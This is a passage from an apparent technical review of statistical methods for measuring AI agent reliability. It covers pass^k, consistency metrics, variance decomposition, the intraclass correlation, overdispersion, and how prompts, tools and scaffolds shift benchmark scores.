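For the paper's pass^20 column, Li and colleagues chose the simple estimate, (c/20)²⁰, because the unbiased one is zero for every task with a failure and so cannot be used to distinguish weak models. The simple estimate has a large upward bias at this k. For a task with a true p of 0.9, pass^20 is 0.12, but the simple estimate from 20 trials averages 0.26. GPT-5.4's published pass^20 is 30.62%, five points above the share of tasks it passed all 20 times, and Grok-4.3's is 0.72% although it passed no task all 20 times. Claude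 Opus 5's published figure is exactly 241/507, so it seems to use the unbiased estimate, and comparing it with GPT-5.4's 30.62% understates the gap between the two models.

### Consistency in outcomes, actions and costs

A buyer may also want to know whether an agent behaves the same way each time, including when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026) took this idea from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers treat unpredictable behaviour as a hazard in itself. They define twelve measures, grouped under consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety. The consistency measures come from repeated trials, in which they ran each of 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors.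 They set the temperature to 0 for every model that has that option.

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed pass rate. With five trials, a task scores 1 if all pass or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the rest, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A task that fails every trial therefore scores the same as one that passes every trial, whereas under pass^k it scores 0.

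An earlier version of the formula mistakenly divided one estimate of the variance by a smaller one whenever a task's trials disagreed, so every task with any disagreement scored zero. Princeton corrected the tracker after four readers noticed the mistake. The outcome scores in Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers 13 agents, are all multiples of 1/26, so they appear to predate the correction. If so, each score is the share of the 26 tasks on which all five trials had the same result, and one agent with 78.5% accuracy was consistent on 13 tasks, while another with 59.2% accuracy was consistent on 17.

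The corrected formula describes only the trials observed and does not estimate what more trials would show. An agent that passes half the time should score 0 under the formula, but with five trials it will score 0.2 on average. Scores from different numbers of trials are therefore not comparable.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the mix of the agent's actions separately from their sequence. The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two trials, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical. The second counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose the booking agent looks up the customer, searches for flights twice and then cancels. In another trial, it searches once before the lookup and once after it, then cancels. On a scale where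 1 means identical, the mix scores 1, but the sequence scores 0.5 because it takes two edits out of four steps.

Resource consistency is calculated from the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of resource use divided by its mean. The score is e raised to the negative of the average coefficient across money, time, calls and other resources. A score of 0.81 means that resource use typically varies by about 21% of its mean, and a score of 0.68 means about 39%.

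Those are roughly the best and worst resource scores in Princeton's current table of 15 agents. The agent with the highest overall reliability has 74.6% accuracy and scores 0.83 for outcomes, 0.87 for the mix of actions, 0.78 for their sequence and 0.81 for resources. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, scores 0.85, 0.79, 0.63 and 0.74 in the same order. The least accurate agent completes only 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for outcomes because it fails consistently.

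All 15 agents score higher on the mix of actions than on their sequence. Rabanser and colleagues describe this as "what but not when", meaning that agents choose similar actions each time but vary the order. The scales of the two measures account for some of that gap. If one trial has two lookups and two searches, and the next adds a third lookup, the mix scores about 0.99 and the sequence 0.80. The extra step is a small difference, but it lowers the sequence score much more than the mix score because it barely changes the proportions of actions.

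Their main finding is that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to the tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to do a task. The team argues that capability alone makes a model reliable only when its accuracy is near 100%. Below that, agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail.

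The evidence for slow progress depends partly on how the overall score is built. Robustness makes up a third of it, and the agents in the tracker already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on robustness, so they have little left to gain. Outcome consistency is also less independent of accuracy than the team suggests. An agent with 50% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0 to 1, but one with 80% accuracy cannot score below 0.36. In the current table, the four agents with accuracy above 74% all score above 0.8 on outcome consistency, and the rest, apart from the weakest, score between 0.55 and 0.73. More capable agents seem to be more consistent in their results, at least at the top of the table. The lag in consistency is clearer for the sequence of actions, where the most accurate agent is among the least consistent.

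### Same verdict, different prescriptions

Two trials can get the same grade even when the agent acted quite differently in each. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Same Patient, Different Order*, 2026) looked for such cases in MedAgentBench, where an agent reads patient records and files medical orders, such as a test, a drug or a referral. They ran 50 tasks five times each with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7, and compared the orders as well as the grades.

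At a temperature of 0.7, Llama filed an order in at least one of the five trials on 43 tasks, and the orders differed between trials on all 43. On 26 tasks it filed an order in some trials and none in others, and on 28 the clinical content changed, such as the dose or the substance to be measured. Yet the benchmark gave all five trials the same verdict on 22 of the 43 tasks, and that verdict was always a fail.

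Those 22 tasks would correctly get a pass^5 of zero. They would also get an outcome consistency of 1, which is misleading for anyone who wants to know what the agent might do to a patient. Measures of the sequence of actions could also miss the problem, because requesting a different dose is still the same type of action.

The study shows that such cases exist, but Bellibatlu and colleagues do not claim that their rates apply elsewhere. Both models were small and compressed to run on local hardware, and Llama passed only 18% of its trials at the higher temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, Llama's orders differed on 11 of 21 tasks, but never in clinical content. Some of the differences were mechanical, such as an order sent to an address that a real record server would refuse. MedAgentBench does not forward orders to its server, and it sent the agent confirmation that these misaddressed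 orders had gone through.

### Harmless variation and the choice of k

Measures of action consistency mark an agent down for asking its questions in a different order, which is unfair because the same job can be done in different ways. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest leaving these measures out where flexibility is welcome. This objection applies less to pass^k, which uses only the verdict on each trial. In Thinkingbox-Bench, the verdict depends on the final records and sometimes the last message. Li and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the steps taken, so two trials that reach the right state by different steps both pass.

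Pass^k magnifies any fault in the measurement. If 1% of trials fail for reasons unrelated to the agent, a perfect agent's pass@1 drops to 0.99 and its pass^20 to 0.82. Li and colleagues count interface errors and other system failures as failed trials. Their simulated user, a smaller language model, also varies its wording and sometimes invents facts. Two language models that checked its replies flagged 6.3% as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of those flags and found no errors in 60 replies that the models had accepted.

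In 1,000 conversations with each agent, the checkers flagged about 53 of the simulated user's replies to GPT-5.4 and 9 to Claude Opus 5. If such replies make trials fail, some of the gap between the two models on all-20 success comes from the simulated user. A tester can look into this by reading the failed trials on tasks that an agent passed 18 or 19 times out of 20, where a single bad reply or server error makes the most difference.

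The choice of k is a more serious difficulty. With p = 0.9, pass^4 is 0.66, pass^8 is 0.43 and pass^20 is 0.12, so the same agent can look reliable or very unreliable depending on the k that the tester picks. The choice can also change how agents rank. GPT-5.4 is seven points ahead of GPT-6 Astra at k = 1 and about 20 points behind at k = 20.

In some cases, how an agent is used can determine the choice of k. If a company gets the same request 20 times a day and the agent succeeds with probability p each time, p²⁰ is the chance of a day without a failure on that request, and pass^20 averages this chance over the kinds of request in the benchmark. A low pass^20 may be tolerable where a person reviews every result, as with most coding assistants. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant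 but should not work unattended.

Testers also don't have to choose a single value of k. Li and colleagues plot pass^k for every k up to 20. Publishing the number of passes for each task is even better, because readers can then calculate pass^k for any k up to the number of trials. Extrapolating to larger k is unreliable, because an agent that passes 20 out of 20 trials could still have a success probability as low as 0.86. An agent with that probability would pass all 20 about one time in twenty.

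Bellibatlu and colleagues faced the same problem with their orders, because the share of tasks on which the trials differ at least once can only rise as testers add trials. They therefore also report the share of pairs of trials that disagree, which estimates the same quantity regardless of the number of trials. For Llama, this share was 0.78 at the higher temperature and 0.33 at the lower. The same calculation works for verdicts. When the booking agent passes seven of its ten trials, 21 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 47%. Testers need to report this figure alongside pass@1, because an agent that passed only three of the ten would have the same rate of disagreement.

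## Separating task difficulty from run-to-run noise

The rate at which pairs of trials on the same task disagree shows how much an agent's results vary from run to run. A benchmark score also depends on which tasks the designers chose. An agent that scores 60% on 50 booking requests might score 54% or 66% on another 50, even if it always gets the same result on the same request. Repeating trials lets testers separate these two kinds of variation and work out how much further repetition would help.

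### The variance of a score

Suppose testers draw M tasks at random from a much larger set and run each task N times. The score is the average of the M observed pass rates.

The agent's success probability on a task, p, varies across the larger set of tasks because some are easier for it than others. The variance of p across tasks is the between-task variance, written τ² here. A task's observed pass rate over N runs also differs from p by chance, with variance p(1−p)/N. The average of this variance over all tasks is W/N, where W is the within-task variance, the average of p(1−p).

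The two deviations are uncorrelated, because the chance error averages zero on easy and hard tasks alike. Their variances therefore add up to τ² + W/N for one task, and averaging over M independent tasks divides the total by M:

variance of the score = (τ² + W/N) / M

The standard error is the square root of this. Milletarì and Kundu derive the same formula from the law of total variance.

Running more trials per task reduces only the error from run-to-run noise, while adding tasks also reduces the error from differences in task difficulty. The two hypothetical agents that average 60% on 50 tasks show the extremes. The first has a 0.6 chance of passing every task, so the variance between tasks (τ²) is 0 and the average variance within a task (W) is 0.24. The second always passes 60% of the tasks and always fails the rest, so τ² is 0.24 and W is 0. With one trial per task, each score has a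 standard error of 6.9 points as an estimate of the agent's average on the larger set of tasks. Ten trials per task reduce the first agent's standard error to 2.2 points but leave the second agent's at 6.9.

If the claim concerns only the tasks in the benchmark, their difficulty is fixed, so the first term drops out and the variance is W/(NM). A developer who reruns the same test suite after every change to an agent needs this shorter formula, while an airline planning for next month's requests needs the full one.

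The full formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws, which Milletarì and Kundu say may not be true of a real benchmark. If ten of the 50 tasks are versions of the same refund request, they provide less information than ten unrelated requests, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

### Estimating the noise from two trials

Since p(1−p) equals p − p², the average of p(1−p) is the average of p minus the average of p². Those two averages are pass@1 and pass^2, so

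W = pass@1 − pass^2

Two trials per task are therefore enough to estimate W. Suppose a tester runs 50 tasks twice, and the agent passes both trials on 24 tasks, fails both on 14, and passes only one on 12. The agent passed 60 of 100 trials, so pass@1 is 0.60. It passed both trials on 24 of 50 tasks, so pass^2 is 0.48. W is the difference, 0.12, which is half the share of tasks on which the two trials had different results (12/50 = 0.24).

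The between-task variance, τ², is pass^2 minus the square of pass@1, or 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12. τ² and the average within-task variance, W, always add up to μ(1−μ), where μ is pass@1. With one trial per task, a tester can estimate this total but cannot split it into τ² and W.

Statisticians call the between-task share of the total the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + W)

The ICC is also the correlation between the results of two trials of the same task, and in the example it is 0.5. An ICC of 1 means that repeating a task never changes the result, as with the second hypothetical agent. An ICC of 0 means that every task has the same p, as with the first agent.

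Published figures sometimes allow the same split without the results for each task. In the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on 500 software tasks in one scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Each run used the same tasks once, so the variance between runs is W/500. As a rough calculation,

W ≈ 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.11

The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.23. Subtracting the within-task variance leaves about 0.11 for τ², the variance between tasks, which gives an ICC of about 0.5. When the score is used to estimate performance on new tasks of the same kind, its standard error is 2.1 points with one trial per task and 1.6 with ten. Even unlimited trials would only reduce it to 1.5. When the score is used to estimate performance on the same 500 tasks, ten trials per task reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5.

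The split between task difficulty and run-to-run noise is uncertain because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The ICC would be about 0.7 if the true standard deviation were 1.1 points instead of 1.5, and about 0.2 if it were 1.9.

### Why extra trials are not extra tasks

When a tester runs 20 trials of each of 20 tasks, the standard error should account for the fact that the 400 results come from only 20 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu show this in a simulation. They drew success probabilities for 20 tasks at random between 0 and 1 and simulated repeated trials of each. After 20 trials per task, treating every trial as a separate task left the score unchanged at 0.4825, but gave a standard error of 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073 for the wider set of tasks. The incorrect figure keeps shrinking as trials are added, even though the number of tasks stays the same.

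For a claim about these 20 tasks alone, only the noise between trials matters, and the standard error is 0.020. The pooled calculation gives a larger figure because it counts differences in difficulty as noise. That figure is still too small for a claim about tasks beyond these 20, because the calculation divides by the number of trials rather than the number of tasks.

For claims about new tasks, the size of the mistake depends on the ICC. Dividing the correct variance by the pooled one gives

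1 + (N−1) × ICC

If tasks' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ICC is 1/3. With 20 trials per task, the pooled variance is too small by a factor of 7.3 and the standard error by a factor of 2.7. In the simulation, the standard error was too small by a factor of 2.9 because the 20 tasks happened to differ a little more than expected.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) also includes the pooled formula in its recommended protocol. For GPT-4o on the 53 easiest questions in GAIA, with 64 trials of each, the formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 22.7% plus or minus 1.4 points. The interval reported in the paper is about six times as wide, at plus or minus 8.7 points. That matches the correct calculation from the 53 question averages.

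The same distinction matters when testers compare two agents. Milletarì and Kundu compare Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. On the 104 travel-booking tasks in Thinkingbox-Bench, the Microsoft benchmark with 20 trials per task, the pass rate rose from 53.4% (standard error 3.3 points) to 62.7% (standard error 3.5 points). The standard error of the 9.3-point gain was only 1.1 points.

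Comparing two models on the same tasks makes the difference more precise, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. But by a rough calculation from the published figures, noise between trials alone would give a standard error of 1.1 points for the gain. The same is true in the benchmark's other four areas. The published standard errors therefore seem to apply only to these tasks. The retrained model did better on 62 booking tasks, worse on 24 and the same on 18. Some of those changes are noise, but if the true gain also differs from task to task, an estimate of the gain on new booking requests needs a larger standard error.

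### The intraclass correlation in practice

Mustahsan and colleagues propose publishing the ICC alongside accuracy. They ran agents on all 165 GAIA questions and on 50 questions from FRAMES, a test whose questions require information from several documents. Most agents attempted each question 64 times. A language model checked the answers, and trials longer than 120 seconds counted as failures. Neither test is operational in the sense used here, since the agents search and answer questions without changing any records.

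On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models. The ICC can vary by a similar amount across operational tasks. A rough calculation from the means and standard errors that Milletarì and Kundu publish for Qwen3.8-27B before retraining gives an ICC of about 0.34 for banking support and 0.70 for retail.

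The ICC on GAIA fell as Mustahsan and colleagues included more trials, which they attribute to better estimates of each question's difficulty. They conclude that the ICC settles after 8 to 16 trials per question on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest.

Most of the decline comes from the formula used for the published ICC, which estimates τ² by the variance of the questions' average scores. As the derivation above shows, that variance is τ² + W/N, so with two trials the formula counts half of the within-task variance as differences in difficulty. Dividing the published ICC by one minus itself, subtracting 1/N, and converting the result back to an ICC removes the error. The last column of the table applies this correction to the two-trial figures. Both models had web search.

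| GAIA level and model | Accuracy | ICC, 2 trials | ICC, 64 trials | ICC, 2 trials, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.573 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.706 | 0.662 | 0.655 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.199 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.686 | 0.629 | 0.628 |

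In five of the six rows, the corrected figure from two trials is within about 0.01 of the figure from 64 trials. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where the agent passed only 6.6% of its trials on 26 questions, so two trials per question contain very few passes. The advice to run at least 8 or 32 trials therefore comes largely from the uncorrected formula. A single pair of runs can still give an imprecise ICC, because the estimate depends on chance and on the choice of questions.

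### When a low value does not mean an inconsistent agent

The ICC is a ratio, so it can be low because W is large or because τ² is small. When τ² is small, the tasks are about equally hard for the agent, and its results may be steady. An agent that passes every task with probability 0.95 has an ICC of 0, yet two trials of a task disagree less than 10% of the time. If another agent passes half the tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, its ICC is 0.64, but two trials of a task disagree 18% of the time.

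On Level 3 of GAIA, GPT-4o had a lower ICC than GPT-5 (0.304 versus 0.629), even though its repeated trials agreed more often. W, which is (1−ICC) × μ(1−μ), was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so two trials of the same question disagreed about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5. GPT-4o's ICC was lower because it failed nearly every question, which left little variation between questions. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret that ICC as showing that single runs are essentially unreliable on Level 3, and they describe GPT-5 as more consistent.

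The same problem affects their comparison of models on FRAMES. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy, 77%, and the lowest ICC, 0.496, and they describe it as the least stable. By the same calculation, its trials disagreed about 18% of the time, compared with about 17% for DeepSeek's model, which had an ICC of 0.663. GPT-4o with search did have steadier results than GPT-5, with 12% disagreement, so the ICC is not always misleading, but it cannot separate the agent's consistency from differences in task difficulty.

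For this reason, their rule that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises doesn't hold in general. An agent that improves until it passes almost every task will often have a lower ICC, because it no longer fails the hard tasks consistently. Publishing the within-task variance too, which they also recommend, avoids the problem.

They also adopt a scale from medical research, on which a value below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good. In a medical test, a high value means that the measurement distinguishes patients from one another, which is usually its purpose. Here, tasks take the place of patients, so a high value means only that the results distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, while testers usually want to distinguish agents.

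### Models as the units

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses the ICC for that purpose. In its benchmark, an agent starts with $80,000 and runs an online shop for 30 simulated days, buying stock from suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. The score is the shop's final net worth. Each of 15 models ran the shop ten times in the same simulated market, and the models' average scores ranged from $20,856 to $188,488.

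The units are the 15 models, so the between-unit variance measures how much their long-run averages differ, and the within-unit variance measures how much one model's result changes between runs. The ICC for a single run was 0.626. If testers average k runs of each model, the noise variance falls by a factor of k, and the ICC becomes

ICC(k) = k × ICC / (1 + (k−1) × ICC)

This gives 0.893 for five runs and 0.944 for the ten that Pan and colleagues used. They also split each model's ten runs at random into two sets of five and ranked the models on each set. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.898, and the same three models ranked highest in both sets in 98.7% of the splits.

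The ICC of 0.944 is high partly because the field includes models that lose most of their money, and it does not establish the order of the best models. For the top three alone, the same calculation gives an estimate of zero, because their averages differ by less than would be expected from run-to-run noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with $188,488, but its results had a standard deviation of $66,641, and its confidence interval overlaps widely with those of the next two models.

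All 150 runs also took place in one simulated market, so the number of tasks in the variance formula is one. More runs cannot show how much the results would change in another market. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to the market they used.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates an ICC with agent configurations as the units and warns that the ICC can be misleading on its own. A run may finish without a genuine attempt at the task, for example because the agent used the wrong specialist model. The score then combines whether the agent made a genuine attempt with how well it did. The paper analyses the two separately, but also reports the variance for all runs, because excluding runs based on their results can bias the estimate.

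### Scenario, trial and judge

When a language model scores the trials, its judgments add a third source of variation. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) measured all three for agents that handle phone calls. A simulated caller speaks to the agent about an airline booking, a personnel matter in healthcare or an IT problem. For four systems, the study split the variance of each measure among the scenario (the task), the trial and the judge. The judge graded each trial three times. The table gives the range of each share across the four systems. Task completion and turn-taking have no judge share because ordinary software calculates them.

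| Measure | Scenario | Trial | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 33–47% | 53–67% | – |
| Keeps to policy and known facts | 21–42% | 40–65% | 14–21% |
| Moves the call forward | 4–21% | 54–59% | 23–37% |
| Conciseness | 8–26% | 42–57% | 30–38% |
| Turn-taking | 7–22% | 78–93% | – |

The units are scenarios, as in the GAIA study. The ICC for task completion, which is the share of variance due to differences between scenarios, is 0.33 to 0.47. This excludes average differences between the three subject areas, which the statistical model handles separately, so the share due to differences between tasks could be higher across a benchmark that mixes all three.

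Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that the trial is the dominant source of variance and that the judge adds little. The conclusion about the trial holds in nearly every case, although for one system the scenario accounts for slightly more of the variance than the trial does on keeping to policy and facts (41.9% against 40.4%). The conclusion about the judge is too strong for conciseness, where the judge accounts for about a third of the variance and for more than the scenario does in all four systems. Averaging several grades for each trial would reduce the variance from the judge without any new calls.

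They also attribute the trial share to the agents' own behaviour, although, as in τ-bench, it includes variation in the simulated caller. The team regenerated 12% of trials after automatic checks removed conversations in which the caller departed from its instructions, but ordinary differences in the caller's phrasing remain.

A second analysis by Bogavelli and colleagues, which compared several models on the same scenarios, shows how much the ICC depends on the choice of units. For turn-taking, differences between models account for 63% to 73% of the variance, depending on the subject area, and differences between scenarios account for less than 1%. The ICC would therefore be high with models as the units and near zero with scenarios as the units. For task completion on airline calls, differences between scenarios account for more of the variance (27%) than differences between models (3%).

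Another 12% to 14% of the variance in task completion comes from particular combinations of model and scenario, since some scenarios are hard for one model and easy for another.

### More variation than the binomial allows

If an agent attempts a task N times with the same probability p of passing each time, and the trials are independent, the number of passes follows a binomial distribution with variance Np(1−p). Ten trials at p = 0.6 give six passes on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed. Counts from different tasks are nearly always overdispersed relative to a single binomial because tasks differ in difficulty. It is harder to tell whether extra variation remains after a statistical model accounts for difficulty.

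Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, start from the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and calculates p from the difference:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

They then extend it to a beta-binomial model. Here the success probability for each agent and task is no longer exactly the Rasch prediction, but varies around it according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. A single parameter, κ, sets how closely the probabilities cluster around the prediction. In the usual form of this model, the variance of the number of passes is

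Np(1−p) × [1 + (N−1)/(κ+1)]

When κ is very large, the distribution is close to the binomial. For ten trials at p = 0.6, the standard deviation is 1.5 passes under the binomial and 2.6 with κ = 4, an arbitrary value used for illustration. The term 1/(κ+1) is an intraclass correlation that measures how similar one agent's trials on one task are, beyond what ability and difficulty predict.

Buran and Čadek fitted both versions to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. The beta-binomial version fitted markedly better on both. The ranking of agents hardly changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A tester who relies on the standard methods would probably rank the agents in much the same order but be too confident that agents ranked next to each other differ.

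*HoF-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern when automated analysers searched for known software vulnerabilities. The beta-binomial model predicted left-out results much better than the binomial one, by 155 units on a logarithmic scale (standard error 21). Allowing vulnerabilities to differ in how sharply they separate strong from weak analysers did not improve the predictions further. The paper concludes that repeated passes are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

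That correlation has two possible explanations, and the fit alone does not distinguish them. One is that the Rasch model is too simple. It assumes that a task is equally hard for all agents of the same ability, but the phone-call results show that different models have difficulty with different scenarios. The trials could then be independent, with a success probability that differs from the Rasch model's prediction. For a single agent, that difference is already part of τ², and the variance formula still holds.

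The other explanation is that the trials influence one another or share a cause, such as a fault that affected a whole batch. The noise then falls more slowly than W/N as trials accumulate, so the formula gives a standard error that is too small. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which uses mixtures of beta distributions to evaluate models on a small budget, lists its assumption of independence as a limitation.

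## How elicitation changes the score

The formulas so far assume that the agent's settings stay fixed. But testers can rewrite the booking agent's prompt, double its token budget, give it better tools, move the model into another scaffold or fine-tune it. Any of these changes may alter the agent's success probability on every task, and with it pass@1, pass^k and the noise between trials. Two changes can raise the average score by the same number of points but have very different effects on reliability.

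### The same average gain from different tasks

In a hypothetical benchmark of three tasks, an agent has success probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. One change to its settings raises the 0.5 to 0.8, and another raises the 0 to 0.3. Either change raises pass@1 from 46.7% to 56.7%. The average within-task variance was 0.113 before either change. The table gives the variance after each change, along with the gains in percentage points.

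| Change | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass^5 | Gain in pass@5 | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 becomes 0.8 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.083 |
| 0 becomes 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 27.7 | 0.183 |

An airline that gives the agent one chance with each customer would want the first change. The second lets the agent occasionally complete a task it couldn't complete before, which is useful to someone who can check the results and try again, or to a tester who wants to know whether the model can do the task at all.

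The second change also makes later measurements noisier. If testers rerun the same three tasks, the standard error of the score is about one and a half times as large as after the first change. Readers cannot tell which kind of gain the testers achieved from a report that gives only pass@1 before and after a change in elicitation.

### Task information and prompts

Agents sometimes fail because they lack information that the tester could have given them. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 chance of finding the right method for a task and, once it has the method, a 0.8 chance of carrying it out. Its success probability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the prompt names the method, the probability rises to 0.8. If the prompt doesn't name it, even perfect execution would raise the probability only to 0.1.

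*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* measured how the information in the prompt affected an agent's performance on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies (a guide to their distance) from images. The agent's workspace contained specialist models, and on three of the tasks the agent had to find the right one and write code to run it. The team also varied whether the agent wrote out its reasoning, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, the time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes), and the size of the language model. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each task, for 8,640 trials in total.

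Information had the largest effect on all three tasks that needed a specialist. The score gap between the best and worst levels of information was 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between trials of a single configuration. The equivalent figures were 0.2 to 1.3 for model size, 0.1 to 0.3 for the time limit, and about 0.1 for instructions to check the answer.

The galaxy task shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives the share of finished trials whose redshift estimates did not beat a simple baseline by at least a set margin. The baseline assigns every galaxy the average redshift.

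| What the agent was told | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 89.1% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| Also which specialist model to use | 83.8% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Also how to load and call the model | 76.1% | 71.9% | 65.9% |
| Also a full recipe for the task | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Extra time helped only when the agent knew how to call the model but did not yet have the whole recipe.

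The ranking of information above time may not hold elsewhere. The scores exclude the 19% of trials that ran out of time, so the ranking leaves out the most direct benefit of a longer limit, which is that more trials finish. The longest limit was also only four times the shortest. When the team repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect on all three tasks and information came second.

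A full recipe also changes what the test measures, because the agent no longer has to work out the method. That is reasonable if the agent will have such instructions in actual use, as the booking agent has its policy document. It would defeat the purpose if the test is meant to measure whether the agent can find a method by itself.

Telling an agent how to behave had much less effect than telling it facts. Even when the prompt forbade the agent to submit an answer without convincing evidence, the share of trials in which it checked its answer against some reference rose only from 19% to 22%. In most trials, the agent checked only the format.

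The study also compared the effect of settings with the noise between trials. Differences between repeated trials of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance among trials that cleared the minimum score, and about 61% among all finished trials. These shares depend on which configurations the team chose. Without the full recipe, for example, the configurations would have differed less and noise would have made up more of the variance.

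Noise on this scale can hide the effect of a setting. With five trials per configuration, the 95% confidence interval on two of the tasks extended in either direction by about 13% of the distance from a trivial score to the specialist's score. On the galaxy task it extended by 92% of that distance, so comparing two configurations with five trials each could easily miss a large improvement.

### Tools

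An agent cannot change a booking without access to the reservations database, so a missing tool can keep its success probability at zero. But an extra tool can also lower the score. In the fourth task of *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, agents answered 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. The language model alone answered 96.7% correctly. The workspace contained a specialist astronomy model that answered only 67.1% correctly, and agents used it in 99.8% of trials. Their average accuracy was 68.5%. Detailed instructions for running the specialist reduced accuracy from about 71% to 62%.

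The team also tested a tool that compared the agent's draft with the correct solution and returned a score. On the three tasks that needed a specialist, one model closed 82% of the gap between its own unaided score and the specialist's without the tool, and 92% with it. Another model went from 87% to 89%. The share of trials in which agents checked their work against a reference roughly tripled, regardless of the instructions in the prompt.

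Few working systems can offer such a tool, because a system that already had the correct answer would not need the agent. A booking system could offer weaker checks, such as a function that tests a proposed change against the fare rules. The experiment suggests that such a function would help more than asking the agent in the prompt to be careful, though the experiment used only scientific tasks.

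### Scaffolds

The same model's score can also depend on how the scaffold organises its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 139 questions, with five models and three trials per question. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model divides up the task, carries out the parts and reviews progress in three separate roles. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

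The largest difference was for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, where it scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. This 28-point gap excludes trials that hit a particular provider-side error, which mostly affected the two scaffolds with a planning stage. If those trials count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Excluding them would be fair if the error occurred at random, but it came from a tool for fetching web pages and may have been more common on questions that needed the web. Without the error, the gap could therefore have been anywhere between 14 and 28 points.

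The scaffolds also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two both had web search and a text editor. With Opus, those two had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so most of the estimated difference between scaffolds was between agents with different tools. As Starace acknowledges, comparisons with ReAct cannot separate the effect of the tools from that of the scaffold's structure.

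The best scaffold depended on the model. Planner-then-executor gave Gemini 3.1 Pro its highest score on the harder questions, 86.0%. With the same scaffold, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions, 23 points below its best result. GPT-5.5's scores varied across scaffolds by just 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Much of that variation could be noise. If the average within-task variance were 0.08, chance alone would typically put the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds about 4 points apart on the easier questions and 3 on the harder ones.

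Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the affected trials excluded, the three Claude models fit that prediction on the easier questions, where the gaps were 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. On the harder questions the gaps did not shrink steadily; they were 26, 22 and 28 points. All the models ran with reasoning mode switched off, so the gaps might differ under the settings people normally use.

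Scaffolds can affect scores just as much in software maintenance. In the ten-run experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 repaired 63.5% of issues with the minimal scaffold and 34.9% with the one that had more features. Starace also cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on the same benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with more.

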